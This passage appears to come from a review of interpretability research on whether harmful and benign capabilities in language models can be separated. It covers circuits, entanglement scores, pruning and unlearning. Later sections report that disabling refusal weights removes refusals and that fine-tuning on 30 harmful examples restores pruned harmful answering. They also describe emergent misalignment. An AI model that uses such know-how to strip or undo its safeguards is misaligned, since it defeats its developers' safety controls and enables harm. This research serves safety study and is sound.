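The features a researcher finds depend on how many directions she chooses for the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that making the dictionary big enough will not reveal the true features, as some researchers had hoped it would. One problem is feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. The paper also found features in larger dictionaries that combined several from a smaller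 one, so enlarging the dictionary does not simply add detail.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary has one feature for poisons, active both when a model explains how to treat a poisoning and when it explains how to cause one. A larger dictionary might have one feature for poisons in a clinic and another for poisons in a threat. A researcher using the small dictionary would report that the two tasks share a feature, and one using the larger dictionary would report that they don't, even though both studied the same network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a sparse autoencoder as revealing "the" unique set of features.

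Splitting can also make a feature look less important, because each fragment carries only part of the original effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), about 10 per cent of features in Llama-3.1-8B passed one test of specialisation, compared with about 54 per cent in a Gemma 2 model. The paper suggests splitting as a partial explanation, since the Llama dictionary had 32,768 entries, twice as many as the Gemma one. But the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

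Even a well-chosen feature that is active during both tasks may contribute nothing to one of them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level is a claim that someone can decode a property from the activations, and the highest is an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions. A claim that two tasks share a mechanism needs evidence from near the highest level. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that the features are real.

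Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used an autoencoder to reduce the overlap between features as well as to find them. They trained it with 65,536 directions and a penalty on the overlap between them, placed it midway through a small Gemma model, and lightly retrained the model around it. They then swapped the feature for the name "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624. Stronger penalties made such swaps cleaner, with no significant difference in accuracy on school mathematics. At least some of the overlap in an ordinary model therefore comes from its training rather than from the concepts themselves.

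### Circuits

Features describe what a network represents, but researchers use circuits to compare how it works out its answers. A typical language model is made up of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. The connections between these components are called edges, and a circuit is a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

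To find a circuit, researchers need pairs of inputs with different right answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They run the model on the clean input, with "keys", but replace what some of the edges carry with values from the corrupted input, with "key". If the model still prefers "are", it did not need those edges. The standard measure is faithfulness:

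F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the whole model's score on the clean input, m_0 is its score on the corrupted input, and m_C is its score when only the circuit keeps its values from the clean input. If the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs, a model might score 0.8 on the clean input and −0.8 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scored 0.56 would have a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

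Researchers can compare two circuits by their parts or by what they can do. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 contain 180 different edges, so their IoU is 20/180, or 0.11. Cross-task faithfulness is a test of whether one task's circuit can perform the other task. The researcher gives the model task B, keeps clean values only on the edges of task A's circuit, and calculates F.

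### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used both measures in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Many neuroscientists hold that the brain handles language and reasoning in different regions. This view led the three researchers to ask whether language models had developed a similar division without anyone building it in.

The five formal tasks test whether a model gets the form of language right. The model has to make verbs agree with subjects, choose "he" or "she", use words like "ever" only where grammar allows, name the category a thing belongs to, and form plurals of invented words. The five functional tasks require more than correct form. The model has to work out who received an object, recall which box holds which item, recall the colour of an object, choose a year later than a given one, and name a country's capital.

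The models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. For each task in each model, Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples to estimate how much every edge mattered, then took the most important edges until the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The circuits were small, averaging 0.71 per cent of a model's edges for subject-verb agreement and 3 per cent for the colour task.

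| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Measured by IoU, formal tasks overlap little with functional ones, but they also overlap little with each other, so these figures are not evidence of a single language region. The overlap is still well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2 per cent of the edges would have an IoU of about 0.01. The highest value was 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are nearly the same task but share fewer than half of their combined edges. Three tasks that involve tracking a situation averaged 0.27.

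Because the model received the functional tasks in sentences, Hanna and colleagues considered whether the functional circuits might contain the formal ones, and found that they did not. The circuits for arithmetic in pure symbols, which they tested in one model, and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal circuits about as much as the other functional circuits did.

Much of the overlap between the circuits was in the MLP blocks and their connections. Every circuit included every MLP block, and the edges common to all the tasks ran mostly between these blocks, at all depths of the model. Excluding this shared network shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

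Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. The values were low, but circuits performed tasks of their own kind better than tasks of the other kind. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one group that contained no functional tasks. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

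### Why the two measures disagree

IoU gives every edge the same weight, but some edges matter much more than others. If the 20 edges shared by the two 100-edge circuits account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit might perform the other's task fairly well despite an IoU of 0.11. Conversely, two circuits that share 95 of their 100 edges have an IoU of 0.90, but cross-task faithfulness could be close to zero if one of the five missing edges is the only route by which a crucial fact reaches the answer.

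Circuit size also affects these comparisons. If the small circuit for subject-verb agreement lay entirely inside the large one for colours, their intersection over union (IoU) would still be only 0.71/3, or 0.24. Large circuits also tend to do better at other tasks, because they contain more of whatever those tasks need.

Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity because it reflects how much each part matters. But a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

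Including too much of the network in a circuit can also make it appear to transfer to another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, first took the top 2.5 per cent of edges for every task. In one model, the circuit for spelling out a sum in words, without solving it, could then solve sums reasonably well. This ability weakened when they kept only as many edges as each task needed, probably because the fixed-size circuit had included edges that spelling out did not use.

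Their other results help to distinguish a task from its subject matter. The models used similar circuits to solve "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", though the inputs share hardly any tokens. They used different circuits to solve an expression and to spell out the same expression. A model may therefore use different mechanisms for two tasks even if both concern, for example, viruses. The arithmetic circuits also could not fully perform the task of deciding which operation comes first, which a person would treat as a step in solving the sum. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may solve sums differently, such as by using memorised results or rules of thumb.

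### Components, connections and neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons, using six tasks and five models. They switched off each task's circuit and measured how much accuracy fell. If a circuit is specific to its task, switching it off should lower accuracy on that task more than switching off another task's circuit does.

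For circuits made of components, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with the main circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. A researcher would therefore conclude that addition and science questions rely on much the same machinery when looking at components, but on different machinery when looking at neurons.

The neuron circuits were specific but unstable across examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up, on average, only about 4 per cent of each example's circuit, compared with 89 per cent for components (both figures are medians over models and tasks, with the main method). In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, consisting of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads that appeared to have general roles. Li and Subramani point out that tasks may share a component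 because every task needs it, which would not mean that they share an algorithm.

Tasks can also use the same components in different ways. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that pairs of tasks shared substantially more components than connections, which suggests that the model sent information through the same components along partly different routes.

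The circuit found can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani's two methods, applied to the same task, found circuits whose components had an average overlap of only 0.23. The main method alone found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

### Measuring entangled representations

Circuit methods need carefully paired inputs and usually a one-token answer, which makes them awkward for subjects as broad as biology. For those subjects, researchers can compare activations directly. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues worked with image classifiers and proposed a score for how entangled two sets of examples are, where R is the set whose effect a developer wants to keep and S is the set whose effect she wants to remove. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*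 (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt call this score the Variance Entanglement Score (VES) and apply it to language models they trained to have graded degrees of entanglement.

Each example i becomes a point φ_i, taken from the activations of a late layer. Let μ_R and μ_S be the averages of the two sets and μ the average of all the points. Then

VES = (V_R + V_S) / (½ · (|μ_R − μ|² + |μ_S − μ|²))

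where V_R is the average squared distance of the points in R from μ_R, and V_S is the same for S. The top of the fraction measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom measures how far apart the sets are. A high score means more entanglement.

Suppose each example is a single number, with R containing 0 and 2 and S containing 4 and 6. The averages of the two sets are 1 and 5, and the average of all four points is 3. Each set has a spread of 1, so the numerator is 2. The denominator is ½ · (4 + 4) = 4, so the score is 0.5. If we change S to 1 and 3, the spreads stay the same, but the set averages become 1 and 2 and the overall average becomes 1.5. The denominator falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 8.

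The same entanglement score can mean different things in different settings. On a standard set of small photographs, the division Zhao and colleagues called low in entanglement scored about 310, and the one they called high scored about 1,612. Wybitul and colleagues therefore report how the score changes relative to an ordinarily trained model, and check it against two other measures of the distance between sets.

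VES can also mislead in both directions because it depends on averages and spreads, which show where a network puts its inputs but little about how it processes them. If R contains −1 and 1 and S contains −3 and 3, both averages are zero and the score is infinite, even though the sets are easy to separate by absolute value. Conversely, French and English versions of the same sums might form two distant clusters and get a low score, even if the model used one mechanism to add in both languages.

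### Several circuits for one behaviour

So far we have written as if each task had exactly one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

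In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states.

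Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A language model's many tasks might therefore narrow the possibilities, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check.

If a task has several circuits, the measured overlap between two tasks depends on which circuits a researcher finds. Suppose a model can perform task A with edges 1 and 2 or with edges 3 and 4, and task B with edges 1 and 2 or with edges 5 and 6. One researcher could report an IoU of 1 and another an IoU of 0, and both would have found working circuits. Deleting edges 1 and 2 would remove neither capability, because the model could still perform each task with its other circuit.

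The choice of examples also affects which circuit a researcher finds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. In one case, a circuit found from sequence completion alone had negative faithfulness on identifying who received an object, but the circuit found from mixed examples had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks. In another case, the mixed circuit's faithfulness was 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on the other task. A single circuit that performs two tasks is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because the circuit may contain a separate mechanism for each.

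### What shared parts can show

Suppose a company announced that its model's circuits for finding software flaws and for exploiting them had an IoU of 0.4. The two would look like nearly the same capability if we compared that figure with Hanna and colleagues' median of 0.11, but the overlap would look unremarkable next to the 0.56 that Li and Subramani reported for different tasks. To interpret the figure, we would need the IoU for two unrelated tasks and for two versions of one task, measured in the same model with the same method.

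If the two circuits overlapped far more than circuits for unrelated tasks did, and each could perform the other's task, that would be good evidence that the capabilities were entangled. The company should then expect crude attempts to remove one capability to damage the other. But the evidence would not show that the capabilities were identical, because a small unshared part can make a large difference, as a single sign did in the drug-design program.

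A low overlap would not show that the company could easily separate the capabilities either. The few shared edges might be the ones that matter most, or the features they carry might interfere. It also would not show that there were two capabilities, since a model may perform a single task by several routes.

Finding or exploiting a flaw can also take a model thousands of tokens, whereas most of the circuits above explain a single token in models of at most 8 billion parameters. For capabilities that take so many tokens, damaging part of the model and measuring what it can still do is more practical than tracing a circuit.

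## What follows when one capability can be damaged and the other survives?

Doctors learned much of what they know about how the brain is organized from patients who had lost one ability and kept another. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two classic language disorders. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand others fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

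When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a dissociation. Researchers look for dissociations in language models by ablating (switching off or replacing) part of a network and testing what the model can still do.

### Why one dissociation proves little

Suppose that tasks A and B use the same resource, and that A needs 80 per cent of it and B needs 40 per cent. Damage that leaves 60 per cent will stop A and spare B. A fails because it needs more of the shared resource, so this result alone doesn't show that A has a mechanism of its own. The damage also reduces B's spare capacity from 60 percentage points to 20, so a harder version of B might fail.

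If A is the harmful task, this result might satisfy a developer. But the damaged model would also fail every benign task that needs more than 60 per cent of the resource, so she should test it on the hardest benign tasks she cares about. The method would not work if the benign task needed more of the resource than the harmful one.

A double dissociation adds a second kind of damage, which impairs B and spares A. This rules out the explanation that A simply needs more of a resource that both tasks share, because any loss that left too little for B would also leave too little for A.

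Two capabilities can share mechanisms even if damage to the model breaks one and spares the other. Suppose a network has two parts with strengths x and y, both equal to 1 when intact. Task A succeeds if 2x + y is at least 2, and task B succeeds if x + 2y is at least 2. Cutting x to 0.3 gives A a total of 1.6, so it fails, while B still has 2.3. Cutting y to 0.3 does the reverse. Each task can fail without the other (a double dissociation), so they are not identical, but both use both parts.

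Real networks can behave this way too. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging a small network that had no separate modules, as Roll, Kries and colleagues recount in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026).

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to dissociate harmful from benign abilities in language models. They looked for individual weights that a model needs to answer harmful requests but not to do ordinary tasks, then pruned those weights (set them to zero).

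They first collected 412 harmful requests, with answers that each model had given once its refusals were disabled. For every weight W they then calculated

score(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over these examples. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer, so L is low when the model would readily produce that answer. The term ∂L/∂W is the slope of L as W increases. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and removing it would raise L by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore support harmful answers, and weights with positive scores hold them back.

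Many of the supporting weights may also matter for ordinary work, since a model needs grammar to write anything. So the researchers scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large influence in either direction might be worth keeping. They then subtracted one list from the other:

pruned weights = (top fraction q by harmful score) − (top fraction p by benign score)

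In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q was 0.004 per cent and p was 0.07 per cent, so the list of protected weights was more than seventeen times as long as the list of targets. Across models, pruning removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

### What the pruned models lost

Orgad and colleagues rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and relevant its help was. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, using several techniques that get past refusals. In the most severe of their main tests, the best settings cut harmfulness by 82 per cent in Llama, 95 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and 91 per cent in the larger one, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 5 points.

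Those figures come from the same collection of requests that the researchers used to find the weights. On 150 requests from a different collection, pruning Llama lowered its score only from 0.67 to 0.35 under the same severe test. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning clearly impaired harmful answering, but a good deal of it survived in two of the three models.

The effect depended on which weights were pruned. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size in the same places changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmfulness less, and in Llama it also damaged instruction following more.

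Ordinary abilities held up fairly well. Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent and the smaller Qwen model's from 69 to 65. Scores on mathematics, code and general knowledge also stayed close to their old levels. It is hard to attribute this result to harmful answers needing more of some general resource, because competition mathematics is surely more demanding than writing an insult.

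Pruning harmed instruction-following most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. It also affected responses to harmless questions close to subjects that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusal rate on a set of benign questions about financial advice rose from 2 per cent to 70 per cent. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter model now began with an apology in 73 per cent of cases. A developer who relied on standard benchmarks would have missed these changes.

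The researchers chose which weights to prune using only requests for malware, excluding any requests that also involved another kind of harm they planned to test. Pruning those weights also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with the set for answering trivia.

### Facts and harmful answers

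Orgad and colleagues checked whether their method would separate any two abilities by using it to look for weights that support factual recall. In all three models, pruning those weights reduced harmful answering roughly in proportion to the loss of trivia accuracy. So the method does not cleanly separate every pair of abilities.

The two experiments show a single dissociation, because damaging a model's ability to give harmful answers spared its factual knowledge, but damaging its factual knowledge also impaired its harmful answers. We would expect this if giving a harmful answer requires factual knowledge and something else, much as answering arithmetic questions about a chart requires both reading the chart and doing the arithmetic.

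The researchers argue that the pruned weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful answering, but not sufficient for it. A model that kept only those weights would not work at all, because harmful answers also depend on the model's general language abilities. "Distinct mechanism" in the title therefore refers to a few critical parts, and most of the mechanism that produces harmful answers also produces harmless ones.

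### Refusing and answering

The paper reports a double dissociation between answering harmful requests and refusing them. The researchers impaired refusal by pruning the weights with the most positive scores, which suppress harmful answers.

| Model | What they pruned | Harmfulness score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 0.55 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answering | 0.04 | 99% |
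| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.73 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nothing | 0.17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful answering | 0.00 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 0.78 | 4% |

The harmfulness scores come from runs that bypassed refusal, except where pruning had already removed it.

This result is less surprising than most double dissociations, because refusing and complying are alternatives. A model could produce it with a single internal dial that runs from "always refuse" to "always comply". Turning the dial down would remove harmful answers and spare refusals, while turning it up would do the opposite. The earlier argument against a single resource doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when having more of the resource helps both tasks. The two sets of pruned weights also come from opposite ends of one ranking, so no weight could have been in both.

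A change in how readily the model refuses can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because they became rarer even when the researchers prevented the model from refusing. In that condition, the pruned models often produced incoherent or repetitive text.

Refusal and harmful answering also seem to depend on different stretches of the network. Pruning the refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful answering, pruning the weights in any consecutive half of the layers was not enough in either Qwen model. In Llama, 16 of the 32 layers were enough, but 8 were not.

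Comparing the ability to produce harmful answers with the ability to explain why a request is harmful comes closer to the idea of two capabilities. After losing much of the first ability, the models still had the second, but in weaker form. The smaller Qwen model's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. Pruning the weights for explanation itself lowered them to 3.7, only slightly worse, though the test conditions differed slightly. Llama also began to label 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent. When the researchers pruned Llama's explanation weights, its ability to produce harmful answers collapsed as well. The evidence that producing harm and explaining it are separate is therefore weaker than the evidence about refusal.

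### When the separation appears

Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning on copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table gives the largest fall in harmfulness they could achieve while losing at most 5 points of trivia accuracy. All the runs used a technique that often gets past refusals, and the last column gives results after the researchers also disabled the model's refusal weights.

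| Latest stage of training | Refusal weights intact | Refusal weights disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 46% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly worked by making the model refuse more, so much of the effect disappeared when the model could not refuse. After DPO, pruning also impaired the answers themselves. If the researchers allowed a loss of 10 points, the last two figures in the right-hand column rose to 94 and 96 per cent. These losses are substantial for this model, which answered only 33 to 45 per cent of the trivia questions correctly to begin with.

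Whether two abilities are separable can therefore depend on how a model was trained, even if the tasks stay the same. The researchers suggest that safety training concentrates the weights that harmful answers depend on, which makes them easier to remove. Consistent with this, pruning an instruction-following Mistral model without explicit safety training cut its harmfulness by only 12 per cent at the 5-point limit with refusal disabled.

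Whether harmful answering could be separated from general ability also depended on model size. Separation failed in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, worked with significant side effects in the 7-billion-weight model, and was easiest in the two largest models.

But later copies of a model have had more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues accept that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of safety training. A developer could run one by training two copies of the same model on preferences about answers for the same length of time. Only one copy's training data would include examples of refusal.

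### Capability or propensity?

Several of the researchers' results suggest that they mostly changed a propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, rather than removing a harmful capability and keeping the benign ones.

Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different skills, yet pruning the weights for one reduced both. The two tasks are alike in that a safety-trained model has learned to refuse them. The model's scores on ordinary programming hardly changed, so pruning the malware weights can't have removed much of its coding skill. Its answers to harmless questions worsened most when the questions were close to subjects it had learned to refuse. All of this is consistent with the model having lost a general readiness to carry out forbidden requests.

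Retraining supports the same reading. When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, harmful answering largely returned. Thirty examples could hardly have taught a model everything it needed for five kinds of harm, so most of the knowledge must have survived. In the terms used earlier, pruning had mainly suppressed the capability rather than removed it. The recovery was incomplete, however. Some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but lacked usable content, and a second model rated them less useful than answers from unpruned models with the same fine-tuning.

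There is also a case for calling what the pruned models lost a capability. Before retraining, they often failed to give usable answers even when they could not refuse, and a change of preference should not turn an answer into gibberish. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it would succeed when it tried. But repeating one letter is not an attempt at anything, so a model that produces nothing else cannot try, like the man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet.

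Matched pairs of tasks would help decide between these readings. Both tasks in a pair would need the same skill and knowledge, but only one would have a harmful purpose. If a pruned model failed the harmful task and passed the harmless one, the pruning would have affected how it responds to a harmful purpose. If it failed both, it would have lost a skill. Benchmarks of general ability are a poor substitute, because few of their questions need the same skills as the harmful requests.

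This distinction matters for dual-use abilities. A developer who wants a model to find software flaws but not exploit them has to separate two skills that apply to the same programs. Orgad and colleagues separated a broad class of forbidden answers from ordinary work, so she can't tell from their success whether she would succeed.

### Emergent misalignment

The same method can separate learning a behaviour from generalising it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice might suggest that someone with marriage problems steal from their spouse.

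Orgad and colleagues used datasets of bad medical advice, dangerous extreme sports suggestions and risky financial advice. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, recorded its answers to 1,000 other prompts, and used those answers to find the weights that supported the bad behaviour. They then pruned those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

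The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on as readily as unpruned ones, but misbehaved less often outside it. In most cases, removing weights found using one subject also reduced the spread of misbehaviour after training on another. Random pruning had no such effect. Pruning occasionally harmed other abilities. For example, the smaller Qwen model's coding scores dropped markedly when the researchers pruned it using the sports data.

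An earlier version of the paper, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed that the concentration of harmful abilities in a few weights explains emergent misalignment. The current version treats harmful answers and emergent misalignment as distinct problems, although the word "harmful" covers both, because pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases, and by less than it reduced harmful answers.

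### Artificial aphasias

Researchers can compare two deficits more directly by trying to give language models aphasia. In October 2026, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reported a search for attention heads whose removal would make a model's speech resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia.

The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or describe how to make a sandwich. They switched off one head at a time and used a classifier, trained mostly on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, to measure how much each removal made the answer resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Starting with the most effective heads, they removed more until the classifier gave the target disorder a probability above 0.5, then restored any heads whose removal was unnecessary. With 11 models and two tasks, there were 22 model-task pairs. The procedure produced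 Broca-like speech in 15 of them and Wernicke-like speech in 17.

In 13 cases, the two sets of heads could be compared for the same model and task. The sets shared 517 heads in total, three times as many as expected by chance. In the median case, 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one. So two lesions can produce contrasting symptoms even when much of what they remove is the same, as in the example with x and y.

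The type of aphasia also depended on the prompt. On other prompts, the damaged models' language was usually still impaired, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The researchers had found heads whose damage produced one kind of bad answer to one question, which is much less than finding the heads responsible for grammar or meaning. Researchers who claim to have dissociated two capabilities should therefore test the damaged model on tasks they didn't use to choose what to remove.

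Steering did better. The researchers averaged a model's activations as it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the activations of an undamaged model. The classifier then labelled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as the intended type. The directions for the two disorders also overlapped heavily, with typical cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, but each had a small part of its own, and the researchers could use this to separate the impairments. Adding only the part specific to Wernicke's aphasia produced Wernicke-like speech in all 22 cases.

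Other researchers disagree about how closely such damage resembles the human disorders. Wang and colleagues found that removing components linked to a type of aphasia caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones. The effects were more localised in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks.

Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 outputs from five damaged models of about a billion weights each. They found every symptom they looked for, but in combinations unlike those of human patients. Damage to attention components produced at least one symptom in 57 per cent of answers, and damage to MLP blocks did so in 59 per cent. The mixture of symptoms differed somewhat between the two.

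They also found that in a model with 7 billion weights, removing a component from any one layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Other layers may have compensated for the missing component. So if a developer removes part of a network and a benign ability survives, she can't conclude that the ability never used that part.

Damage can also put a network into states that never arose in training, and some deficits may come from those unfamiliar states. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their lesions as a stress test and don't infer a component's normal function from what goes wrong without it.

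### Where a fact is stored

If researchers could find where a network stores a piece of knowledge, it seems they should be able to change it there and leave the rest alone. Causal tracing was an influential attempt to find such places. A researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the probability comes back:

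tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, restored place) − p(answer | noisy subject)

If restoring one layer's activations brought the probability back to 0.401, the effect would be 0.4. A large effect suggests that the restored activations carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues tested whether these results could predict where to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew, and tried to replace each with a falsehood by changing weights in one layer at a time. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect for that fact and layer raised the figure only to 94.8 per cent. At the layer the editing method normally used, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect.

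Causal tracing measures where information about the answer is present as the model runs. An edit only has to change the answer, and there may be many places where it can do so, because a later layer can override what an earlier one supplied. In GPT-J, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

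*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning in 2025. They found that targeting the weights picked out by localisation techniques did not make knowledge removal work better.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem lay in how researchers had searched for the parts of a model to edit. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the parts that extract an answer and format it. The fact enters the activations earlier, in layers that look up information about the subject, so editing only the later parts could leave it available to anyone who asked for it in another way.

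They tested this on facts about which sport each athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and picked the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes by adjusting weights only in those layers. These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits guided by causal tracing.

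They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the original knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. This comparison comes from a single task because the original facts in the others were too easy or too hard to recover, whatever the editing method. Even so, it suggests that an edit's location can affect how thoroughly it removes a fact, even when location doesn't predict whether the edit will change the answer.

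### Planting knowledge in a known place

In all these studies, nobody knows where the model stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let the data for each group update only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They selected three groups for the models to forget and three to keep.

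The researchers then applied existing unlearning methods and measured whether each had changed the right weights. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method scored 0.915 when the researchers supplied the location of the knowledge.

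The best existing method, SimNPO, was nearly as good as the informed method at stopping the model from giving the addresses. But it changed the model's weights almost indiscriminately, even though the model's answers suggested that it had lost only that particular knowledge. Further training recovered fewer addresses after the informed method than after SimNPO, though the two methods did equally well on phone numbers and driving licences.

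Even perfect localisation might help less in an ordinary model, whose training does not confine each fact to a fixed set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in such a model may not be very localised. In their test, SimNPO forgot more than the other two existing methods but also did the most damage to the model's general performance.

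## What do the side effects of unlearning reveal?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or abilities. Developers attempt it because retraining a large model without the unwanted material would cost too much. Most attempts also weaken abilities the developer wanted to keep, which researchers call collateral damage. Critics of the separability claim often treat this damage as evidence that the harmful and benign capabilities were already connected.

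### Forgetting one thing and keeping the rest

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what she wants to remove, and the retain set covers what she wants to keep. Most methods then adjust the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

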